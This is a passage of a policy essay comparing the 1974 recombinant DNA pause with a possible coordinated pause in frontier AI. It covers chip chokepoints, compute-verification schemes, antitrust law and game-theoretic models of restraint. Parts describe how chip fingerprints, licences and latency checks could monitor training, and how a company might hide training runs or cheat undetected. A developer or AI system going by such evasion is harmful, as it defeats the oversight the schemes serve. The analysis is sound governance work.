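An AI chip passes through several companies before a developer can train on it, and only a few companies do the work at most stages. Each stage is a potential chokepoint, a point where few parties supply an input that users cannot easily replace.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a supplier or government could require |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Sales and servicing only for chipmakers that screen their customers |
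| Fabrication | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | No orders from unapproved designers, and a count of the chips each buyer receives |
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD | Built-in location checks, usage records or licences that expire |
| Hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Identification of customers, reports of large jobs, and an end to jobs above a limit |

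The stage with the fewest suppliers is lithography, which prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML, a Dutch company, makes this light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and steers it with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Each machine costs well over $100 million. It also needs regular maintenance, so ASML keeps some influence over a chipmaker after the sale.

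TSMC, which has most of its factories in Taiwan, makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on it, so a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips also need. American and allied governments already use this supply chain to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

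Hosting differs from the other stages because the chips never leave the supplier. A cloud company knows who its customers are, how many chips each is using, and roughly how much data those chips exchange, and it can switch the chips off. Boyer's laboratory briefly did something similar for other biologists. Betlach recalls that scientists sent in DNA from all sorts of organisms for her to clone. When worries about safety arose, she and her colleagues put the clones on a shelf and stopped. Later the laboratory sent vectors to other scientists, who did the cloning themselves, so it could no longer halt the work.

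But a rule for cloud companies alone would apply unevenly, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, while Google would be its own supplier.

### Using the chokepoint for a pause

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, makes the general case for regulating AI through compute. Large clusters can be detected, suppliers can deny users access to them, officials can count the chips, and few companies make the chips. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Compute is therefore a promising way to enforce a pause, but the simplest method, ending chip sales, would do little at first because the world already has enough AI chips for hundreds of training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ending sales would limit how large training runs could become, but companies could keep training on the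 machines they have.

A pause therefore needs some control over chips already in use. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether a developer had broken a rule on large training runs. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model parameters it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, detailed enough for an inspector to repeat short stretches and confirm that they produce the same fingerprints.
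3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build a secret cluster from unregistered ones.

Inspectors could then check a sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose that 30,000 of the world's roughly 15 million chips, or 0.2%, took part in a forbidden run. An inspector who examined *n* chips at random would find at least one of the guilty ones with probability

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

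which is about 95% when *n* is 1,500. That is a manageable number of inspections. However, the calculation assumes that the list of chips is complete, that their owners cannot tamper with the fingerprints, and that inspectors can reach any chip they select. Nobody has put such a system in place, and owners have already installed millions of chips without one.

Another approach is to build licensing into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, discusses licences that an authority would have to renew for a chip to keep working properly. If the authority withheld renewal during a pause, the chips would stop being useful for training without anyone visiting them. This would be hard to secure, because owners have physical possession of their chips and a strong reason to defeat the restriction. A flaw in the licensing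 system could also let an attacker disable data centres that run hospitals or banks.

A more modest feature would reveal where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. This could expose smuggling, but it would not reveal what the chip was computing.

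Proposed treaties would use access to chips as a reward. Belfield suggests an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement that would bar uncertified countries from importing advanced chips. His plan would regulate development instead of stopping it, but the threat of losing chip imports could also support a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 goes much further. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. The training limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and about 1/460 of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3, so the companies could not retrain most of the models they now sell.

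All these schemes have to distinguish training from other uses, unless they shut down everything, and this has become harder. In the main stage of training, thousands of chips exchange corrections to the parameters at every step, while a chip serving customers mostly works in a small group. But in the later stage, when the developer rewards good answers, the model spends much of its computing time producing answers to be graded, which looks a lot like serving customers. An inspector would have to look for the occasional parameter updates, and a company trying to hide them could make that difficult.

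### Where compute is the stronger control

The most important physical difference between plasmids and chips is that plasmids multiply. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes under good conditions, so one bacterium carrying pSC101 could in principle have a billion descendants in ten hours. A recipient needed only one delivery, and after that Cohen could not cut off the supply. An AI developer has to buy or lease every additional chip and return for each new generation, which gives suppliers repeated chances to refuse.

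Control over compute strongly limits advances at the frontier, but this advantage lasts only until training ends. A finished model's parameters are as easy to copy as a plasmid, and running them takes so few chips that controlling large clusters does little to stop the spread of models that people can download.

Advanced chips also take much longer to replace. Biologists replaced pSC101 within about eighteen months because plasmids and viruses were abundant in nature and a small group could adapt one with ordinary equipment. ASML and its partners worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production. A competitor starting now would know that the technology can work, but would still need the light source, the mirrors and hundreds of specialised suppliers. So a pause of seven months, or even several years, could end before anyone outside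 the present supply chain had a full replacement.

This is true of the supply chain as a whole but less true of any one company in it. If Nvidia refused to supply a developer, Google or Amazon might supply it instead. Developers can also get around a shortage by using less computing power to get the same result, or by spreading a training run across scattered sites that are harder to find.

### Where it is the weaker one

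Cohen's conditions were more selective than limits on compute can easily be. He barred recipients from using certain kinds of DNA but left them free to clone genes from flies, frogs and sea urchins, so most gave up nothing they wanted. A compute limit restricts the amount of training, and nobody can tell from the number of operations whether a model will be dangerous. The limit would stop a model intended for drug research along with one that might help people carry out cyberattacks, so developers would have much more reason to resist or evade it than Cohen's recipients had.

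But selective terms are nearly impossible to check, because a supplier can't see what another laboratory does with a tube of bacteria. Experience with later plasmids suggests that trust sometimes failed. By 1977 the NIH required vectors to be approved and then certified by its director. Boyer's laboratory had made pBR322, an improved successor to pMB9, and many scientists already had it when it was approved but not yet certified. Betlach says that callers asked whether they could use it and that she told them it was approved, which some may have taken as permission. She thinks somebody in the department probably did use it too early, by mistake, in work on cloning the insulin gene, which several laboratories were racing to do. Yi cites this breach as a reason to doubt Stanford's claim that its patent on the cloning method would help to control how people used it.

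A frontier training cluster is far easier to find than a misused plasmid, since it uses as much electricity as a city and takes years to build. A government that knows where the clusters are could in principle put inspectors inside them, and a cloud company can already monitor its own machines. But a company that owns its chips does not currently have to prove to anyone what it is training on them. Outsiders can therefore check that a large cluster exists much more easily than whether its owner is keeping to an agreement.

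The suppliers' motives are also very different. Cohen used the plasmid himself, shared some of the worries about it, and signed the Berg letter. He expected his colleagues to keep their word because they respected one another, and he lost nothing when a tumour-virus experiment did not go ahead. Even so, he was a reluctant regulator who had delayed a rival to secure scientific priority and later voted against the Asilomar statement. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have much less reason to want restraint, because they earn more when developers train larger models. Amazon and Google have invested in their customer Anthropic. If Google cut off a rival developer in the name of safety, other companies and the authorities would reasonably ask whether it had done so for commercial advantage.

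Governments would therefore probably have to impose any conditions strict enough to produce a pause. American and Dutch officials can already restrict where Nvidia and ASML sell, whereas no official in 1974 could have decided who received Cohen's plasmid. But Cohen wrote his memo to show that biologists could manage without such government control. A pause that depended on export licences and inspectors could hold among companies that did not trust one another, and it would owe little to their being a small community.

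## Personal ties, common funders and visibility

The biologists kept to their 1974 pause without inspectors or licences. They learned of one another's plans at summer courses and small meetings, most of the Americans relied on the same federal agency for money, and they meant to publish whatever they did. Five AI companies could match the size of the 1974 field and still have little of the personal contact, shared funding and openness that made the biologists hold back.

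### From a summer course to a worldwide request

In June 1971 Janet Mertz attended a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where she told her instructor, Robert Pollack, and others about the experiment she and Berg were planning. Mertz had already passed on some of Pollack's objections by the time he telephoned Berg, Fredrickson writes. Pollack also reportedly complained in his last lecture that nobody should do the first and messiest experiments in secret and then present everyone else with the result at a press conference. When Berg postponed the experiment that autumn, he rang Pollack to tell him and to ask for help organising a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. Pollack suggested people to invite, and the conference was held at Asilomar in January 1973.

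It helped that the objection came from a neighbouring speciality. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that many of the early experimenters had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and knew little about handling microbes, so microbiologists, who were used to safety rules, had to point out the danger. Peterson adds that in most fields such conversations would have led to pressure to be careful, but nobody would have suggested stopping the work.

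Friendship also shaped the National Academy of Sciences study that followed. Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, that Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the 1973 Gordon Conference, was a friend of Berg's and had worried with him about the virus experiment in 1970. When the Academy wanted someone to lead its study, Singer suggested Berg. He picked the other members, and two of them, Watson and Norton Zinder, already sat with him on an informal advisory group at the National Science Foundation.

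The Gordon Conference participants voted twice. Grace quotes Singer's recollection that they decided overwhelmingly to write to the Academy, and then, by a smaller but still substantial majority, to publish the letter. Publishing it made their concern known beyond people who knew each other.

For those more distant readers, the signatories' reputations partly took the place of personal ties. The historian Sheldon Krimsky wrote that the list of names on the Berg letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology." Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans and Berg all won one within six years. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had not signed, responded with a 16-page memorandum and sent hundreds of copies around the world. He pledged to stop plasmid experiments he was already doing and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson,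 who ran a public health laboratory in London, objected to the letter. *Nature* had dropped a word from its version, which made it look as though the signatories wanted to ban his long-standing research, and he wrote in to complain that the statement was pompous.

Evidence from the same years also suggests that personal ties were not always enough. The NIH adopted Andrew Lewis's proposal that anyone receiving his hybrid viruses first sign a memorandum about precautions. Fredrickson mentions in a note that a number of researchers did not keep to what they had signed. They belonged to much the same small community and had made a specific written promise to a colleague.

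### What "universally observed" rests on

The claim that everybody kept to the moratorium comes mainly from Berg, who led it. He described the pause as "universally observed", despite widespread consternation among scientists, in a 2004 essay for the Nobel Prize website. Cook-Deegan, who had no part in organising it, says more cautiously that nobody knows of a violation. The two claims differ because no one was checking, and a biologist who tried a deferred experiment one weekend and then destroyed the bacteria would have left no trace.

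Still, a secret experiment would have been of little use. Fredrickson points out that a scientist's main reward is credit for a discovery, which requires publishing the evidence. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to admit it in print or wait until the moratorium ended to publish. The list of deferred experiments was short, and the wait was seven months. Compliance was therefore probably very high, though nobody can show that it was universal.

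Compliance with the later guidelines needs a separate explanation, because they covered many more experiments than the moratorium and lasted for years. The NIH made them a condition of its grants, and because it paid for most of the research, nearly all American biologists had to follow them. Grace notes that scientists had kept to the moratorium even though nobody enforced it this way. NIH funding therefore explains compliance with the guidelines much better than it explains the pause. It may have had some influence on the pause too, because the Berg letter had publicly asked the NIH to write rules, and scientists who depended on its grants could guess that it would.

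The NIH used this power even on weak evidence. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School openly called the dangers imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, officials held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while they investigated, then concluded that he had followed the rules. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did break the rules. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the required approvals. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan counts only one other known violation of the guidelines.

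### The insulin gene

That other violation was the early use of the plasmid pBR322 at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1977. Betlach said it was a mistake, which seems true of the first few weeks.

In mid-January the NIH's advisory committee approved pBR322 provisionally and asked for more safety data. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, and a colleague rang Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich started cloning the rat insulin gene. At a meeting on 4 February he and others learned that the director of the NIH still had to certify the plasmid. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. Then William Rutter, the head of the department, telephoned the NIH's deputy director to discuss the matter. Rutter later testified that he had conducted the call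 so that it would not create a need for formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May his superiors announced the cloning of the gene at a press conference. They credited another plasmid, pMB9, and did not mention the breach.

A federal judge reviewed these events in 1995, in a patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. He found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules after 4 February, kept purified DNA from the forbidden clones, and published data from pBR322 as though they came from pMB9. Part of the evidence came from Walter Gilbert, whose Harvard group had competed with UCSF for the gene. He compared the published sequences with Ullrich's notebook and found matches that were very unlikely to be chance. The judge also cited laboratory head Howard Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded: "Lay low. Not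 approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge ruled that the researchers' conduct made the patent unenforceable. The university appealed, and in 1997 a higher court reversed that ruling because a breach of NIH rules had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent.

The experiment endangered nobody. Tests later showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmids the NIH had already certified. Colleagues could watch one another well enough to notice the breach, but only after the work was done. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard rumours from a technician in May. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines found out in September, when a reporter for *Science* called to ask about it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported in October that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly, since a Harvard team was taking much longer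 over similar experiments.

This episode resembles frontier AI more than any other in the affair. Several groups were racing for the same result, a company was offering money for it, and the research moved hour by hour while the committee that made the rules met every three months. The 1974 moratorium was never tested under these conditions.

### A small circle and its critics

Berg could organise a pause quickly because the scientists involved were a close community, but that closeness also made people suspicious of the pause. He picked the guests at Asilomar, and he and the other organisers wrote the conference statement overnight. They hoped to avoid a formal vote on it, and edited it again after the participants insisted on voting. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Grace also reports a more serious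 charge by Henry Bourne, a historian of UCSF's medical school. Relying on what Cohen and Boyer told him, Bourne suggests that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to say what they thought or vote as they wished.

Other critics objected to the lack of experts in public health and the environment, who would have had less to gain from the research. Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone." Its authors, several of them molecular biologists themselves, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed the letter.

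Some people did dissent openly. Andrew Lewis refused to sign his panel's report on animal viruses and wrote his own minority report asking for stricter conditions. A day later the panel issued a version closer to his position, and everybody signed it. Joshua Lederberg joined Watson and Cohen in voting against the final statement, and Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response," as Distillations reports. But Watson and Lederberg had Nobel Prizes and could be unpopular without much risk, so we can't infer much from their votes about what a young researcher felt free to do.

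Berg replied that the scientists had raised a question about immediate hazards to health and had to answer it. He wrote that human genetic engineering and the other subjects critics wanted on the agenda were still far in the future. He also pointed out that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants and were free to describe and criticise everything afterwards. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one to the charge of exclusion, because the reporters watched a decision that other people made.

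### The circle around frontier AI

The people who run the leading AI companies know each other at least as well as the signatories of the Berg letter did. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. Amodei worked at Google and then at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, which Hassabis co-founded and Google bought. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, later went to Microsoft to lead its consumer AI work.

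Researchers move between companies just as much. Jan Leike worked on AI safety at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in 2024 and moved to a new start-up, Thinking Machines, a few months later. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

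But many of these ties come from quarrels. Anthropic's founders started the company because they disagreed with how OpenAI was developing, and Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. Pollack's call annoyed Berg, yet within months the two were planning a conference together. Musk and Altman seem unlikely to do the same, although both endorsed Amodei's essay the same weekend.

Confidentiality makes a bigger difference than bad feeling. Mertz could tell a roomful of people what she was going to do next, as was normal at a summer course, and Pollack could object because he heard about the experiment before anyone had done it. An employee who described a company's next training run to a class would probably be fired. Researchers who move between companies take a lot of knowledge with them, but they have signed agreements not to share it, and the new employer mostly wants it in order to compete.

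The companies do have places to meet. In January 2017 Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel at an AI conference deliberately held at Asilomar. One of the conference's principles was to avoid a race that would lead developers to cut corners on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of dangerous behaviour and published the results. All of this cooperation between rivals concerns how to develop models safely, and none of it commits them to slow down.

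*Pacing the Frontier* comes closer to the subject. In it, 1,171 employees asked the US government in July 2026 to back tools for slowing automated AI development. It is more like the letter from the Gordon Conference than the Berg letter. The conference participants also asked an outside authority to take up a problem they couldn't settle among themselves. The eleven who signed the Berg letter promised to defer experiments in their own laboratories, but the employees made no such promise. In the thirteen months between the Gordon Conference and the moratorium, the Academy handed the question to a scientist who could stop his own work and persuade others to do the same.

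### Who pays

No single institution funds the AI companies the way the NIH funded biologists. Google and Meta pay for their models with revenue from advertising and other business, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors and customers. A company that lost one source of money for breaking a pause could look for another, whereas a biologist who lost NIH support in 1976 had very few other sources of funding.

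The closest equivalent in form to a common funder is a shared investor. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and supplies chips to most of the industry, so it has influence over several rivals, but it has little reason to use it for a pause. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025, and has since agreed to invest in Anthropic. Large pension and index funds hold shares in nearly all the listed companies, but they could not order a pause. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Google's two founders do at its parent company.

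The US government is a customer of nearly all the companies able to train frontier AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government can attach conditions to what it buys, but these sums are small for companies that spend billions on data centres. This gives it less leverage than the NIH had over the Asilomar scientists, whose research the NIH was funding.

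In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees safety. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. He called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary. Courts cannot enforce it, and companies do not lose grants for ignoring it.

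The accord's list of signatories is its most useful feature for a future pause. It includes Meta, whose chief executive had argued against an industry-wide slowdown two weeks earlier, and Nvidia, which supplies the others. The Berg letter was also voluntary, but it named the deferred experiments, so anyone could tell whether a published paper broke the moratorium. The accord's terms don't prevent a company from training even the largest model in history.

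### What outsiders can see

Biologists published to be first. AI companies also like to be first, but being first wins them customers, and they can win customers without explaining how they made the product. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Other developers have become more secretive since. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford and other universities compile, developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and only about 40 in 2025.

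This means that a released model does not confirm that a company kept its promise in the way a biology paper did. Epoch AI has no estimate of the training compute even for some models already on sale. A company might also finish a training run months before it released anything, or use the new model only internally. Internal use would give it much of the benefit as soon as training ended, for instance by having the model write code for its successor. The biologist who broke the moratorium gained nothing from doing so until he told people.

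In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed one remedy, which was to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, so two of the five leading developers backed the idea as of early October 2026. Whether it would help with a pause depends on what the evaluators can see. They can test a finished model for dangerous abilities without access to the schedule for the computing clusters, but they would need that access to check that nobody has started a forbidden run. They would also need permission to tell outsiders what they had seen, and funding from somebody other than the company.

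The external auditors in the White House accord would cover more companies, but auditors who visit only occasionally see mostly what the company has prepared. The UCSF affair suggests how much they could miss. The university's own committee discussed the breach in June 1977 without realising that anyone had broken the rules, because the people involved had not told it enough.

That breach came to light because a technician talked and a reporter followed it up. The AI companies employ thousands of people, many of whom have already signed a public statement about the speed of development, so a secret violation of a pause would be risky. Since January 2026, California has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. For the moment, these employees may be a better safeguard than any auditor. They would be much more useful if the companies had promised something precise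 enough for an employee to recognise a violation.

### What competition law allows

If the heads of five AI companies met and agreed to stop certain work, as Berg's committee did, they might be breaking the law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the classic case, but rivals who agree to hold back a better product also harm customers. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers for conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A prosecutor would see an agreement between AI companies to delay their next generation of models as similar to these cases.

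Since 1978, American courts have been unfriendly to the obvious defence of an AI pause, that it would protect the public. That year the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The justices held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that blame racing for the danger would be making nearly the same argument. Courts have been more tolerant of industries that set technical safety standards through a fair and open procedure, so a rule against releasing a model until it passes a certain test is legally safer than a rule against training one.

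Any company can lawfully pause on its own, and its rivals can decide separately to do the same. Companies may also jointly ask Congress or the president for a law that slows them all down, since the courts protect petitions to the government even when competitors make them together. If the government then orders a pause, the companies can obey without having conspired. This is one reason executives who say they favour restraint so often appeal to Washington. A company takes a legal risk if it offers to stop on condition that the others do. The Federal Trade Commission has treated a similar invitation about prices as a violation, even though it was made publicly.

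*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and informs the others, who pause related work too. All of them resume once they have met agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rest on public pressure alone, an agreement among the developers, an auditor they all hire, or a law requiring them to take part. The paper identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Relying on public pressure or a law avoids most of this difficulty, because the companies then make no agreement with each other.

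There are several ways for the government to make room for the versions in the middle:

- The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue. This is quick, but it doesn't stop a customer or a smaller rival from suing.
- Congress can pass an exemption. In 2015 it did this for companies that share information about cyberattacks, and since 1984 it has limited the damages that partners in a registered research venture may have to pay.
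- The president can use the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

The last of these needs no new law, but it does need a president who wants the companies to slow down. Signing a document at the White House does not have the same effect. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices could not use federal officials' knowledge and approval as a defence. The companies in the September accord would therefore need something more formal before they could add a pause to it.

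## Whether fewer actors make restraint easier

Each of the five leading companies can pause on its own, and together they can ask Washington for a law requiring all of them to pause. Until such a law exists, neither step stops a company that wants to keep training. The argument from small numbers depends on the claim that five companies are more likely than fifty to hold back without a law. Economists have studied versions of that claim since the 1960s.

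### Olson's small groups

Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the best-known answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote about trade unions, lobbies and cartels, which produce benefits that all their members enjoy whether or not they contributed. A member of a large group bears the full cost of his own contribution, gets only a small share of the benefit, and can stop contributing without anyone noticing. In a small group, his share may be large enough for him to contribute even if nobody else does. If it isn't, the others will at least notice if he stops, and may stop too. Olson expected large groups to fail unless somebody compelled members to contribute or offered a reward only to contributors.

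A pause in AI is harder to achieve than most of Olson's examples because one company can defeat it by not joining. A lighthouse still works if only four of five shipowners pay for it, but if four of five companies stop training, the fifth can keep advancing the frontier. Olson saw the same difficulty in cartels, which need nearly every seller to take part because a seller who stays out profits from the high price the others maintain. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of joining a pause, whatever the others do. All five of five companies would then join 59% of the time, but all twelve of twelve only 28% of the time. Having fewer companies therefore helps, though any one of the five can still demand concessions before joining.

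### A pause as a repeated game

After signing, each company must repeatedly decide whether to keep its word. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which players can respond to what others did earlier. Suppose each company earns *r* per period while everyone holds back. A company that secretly continues training earns a larger amount, *d*, in each of the *k* periods before the others find out. After that, everyone races openly and each earns *p* per period, which is less than *r* because racing is expensive and dangerous. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

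Holding back for good is worth r / (1 − δ). Cheating brings *d* for *k* periods and *p* from then on, which is worth

[d(1 − δᵏ) + pδᵏ] / (1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating when

δᵏ ≥ (d − r) / (d − p)

The number of laboratories affects how easy restraint is only by changing the payoffs. In a hypothetical example, the industry splits 100 equally per period if every laboratory holds back and 40 if they all race, while a laboratory that races when the others hold back earns 60, however many rivals it has.

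| Laboratories | Periods before detection (*k*) | Each earns by holding back (*r*) | Each earns by racing (*p*) | Smallest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 0.97 |

Going from four laboratories to twelve raises the required δ from 0.70 to 0.91. If there are still four laboratories but cheating takes three periods to detect, the required δ rises to 0.89, so slow detection makes restraint nearly as hard to sustain as tripling the number of laboratories does.

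The number of laboratories matters in the example because it assumes that one cheat can take most of the market from everyone else. If a cheat's earnings also shrank as the number of laboratories grew, say to 240 divided by *n*, the required δ would be 0.70 for any *n*. The assumption seems fair for AI, where customers can move to a better model in an afternoon. It fits molecular biology less well, since a biologist who cloned one forbidden gene would not have taken the credit for everyone else's work.

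The biologists were also close to *k* = 0, because they gained nothing from a forbidden experiment until they published it. At *k* = 0, the left side of the condition is 1, and restraint holds for any number of players who prefer a joint pause to a race. An AI company, by contrast, can use a secret model for months before anyone outside finds out.

A firm's δ depends on both how much it discounts future profits and the chance that there will be no next period in which rivals can respond. A firm that discounts its profits at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.98 per quarter, which is high enough for every row of the table. If it also sees a 10% chance each quarter of the race ending for good, it must multiply that δ by 0.9. The result is 0.88, which is high enough only for the two rows with quick detection and few laboratories.

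Mistakes are another reason to prefer small groups. If each company has a 2% chance per period of wrongly appearing to break the pause, four companies will have a false alarm in about 8% of periods, and twelve in about 22%. Agreement is also harder when companies are unequal, even if there are only a few. A pause keeps competitors in their current order, which favors the leader. In the example with four companies, one with only a tenth of the market would need a δ of 0.89 to keep to the pause, even if violations were detected after one period. The pause therefore holds only if the company that gains least from it keeps to it.

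### When a cheat keeps its lead

This all assumes that rivals can make a laboratory regret cheating. Let *w* be what the cheat earns after the others discover the cheating; *w* then replaces *p* in the condition. With two laboratories and one period before detection, *w* = 20 gives a threshold for δ of 0.25, which is easy to meet. If the cheat keeps part of its lead and earns 45, the threshold rises to 0.67. Once *w* exceeds the 50 that each laboratory earns by holding back, no value of δ is high enough.

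In the extreme case the lead is permanent, and a laboratory that races while the other holds back earns 60 in every period, compared with 50 if both hold back. A laboratory that holds back while the other races is left permanently behind. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up earning 20. Having only two players does not help, because neither can deter the other by threatening to punish it later.

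### A race that only one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) starts from that extreme. In its model, *n* teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, using the winner's own safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Failure is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking in determining who wins.

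If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, μ / (en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. The number of teams matters because a team is harmed by its own carelessness only if it wins. It expects to win half the time with two teams and a tenth of the time with ten, but cutting safety improves its chances by about the same amount in both cases.

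With μ = 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the outcome worse in every row of the table, and so does giving teams more information, at least when there are two of them. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, but without that information it has no reason to do so at that moment.

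Adding teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend fewer teams in most situations, and suggest that teams merge.

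The model covers how careful teams are during a race. Teams in it can't make promises, watch each other and respond, so it has little direct bearing on a pause. Its finding about information need not conflict with the repeated game, where players need to catch cheats quickly, because the two concern different information. In a pause, companies need to know whether a rival is training, while a race becomes more dangerous when they know how good the rival's models are. An evaluator inside a company could report whether it is training without revealing how good its models are.

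In November 2026 OpenAI began to publish the second kind. *People must remain in control of the future* announced that the company would reveal its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. OpenAI hoped this would become a shared yardstick for limits on all developers, but a rival might also learn from the figures exactly how far it needs to go to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues admit, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

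### Pausing while AI does the research

As AI takes over the work of improving AI, a pause also puts a company further behind its competitors. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. At present, its competitors would gain about a month. If Anthropic had models that could do all of its research, thousands of copies working around the clock might make several months' progress in that time and use it to speed up further research. The gap would then keep widening after OpenAI resumed.

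That would change every part of the repeated game. A company that cheated would earn more while undetected and keep more of its lead afterwards, and companies that expected this change soon would expect fewer future periods in which to punish cheating. The same five companies might manage a pause this year but not next year, even if no new competitor appeared.

Nobody knows how close this is. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. That doesn't mean research goes three times as fast, since agents can do many easy tasks while the important experiments wait for chips or for a person to decide what to try. Still, the estimate suggests that the progress lost in a month's pause has begun to grow.

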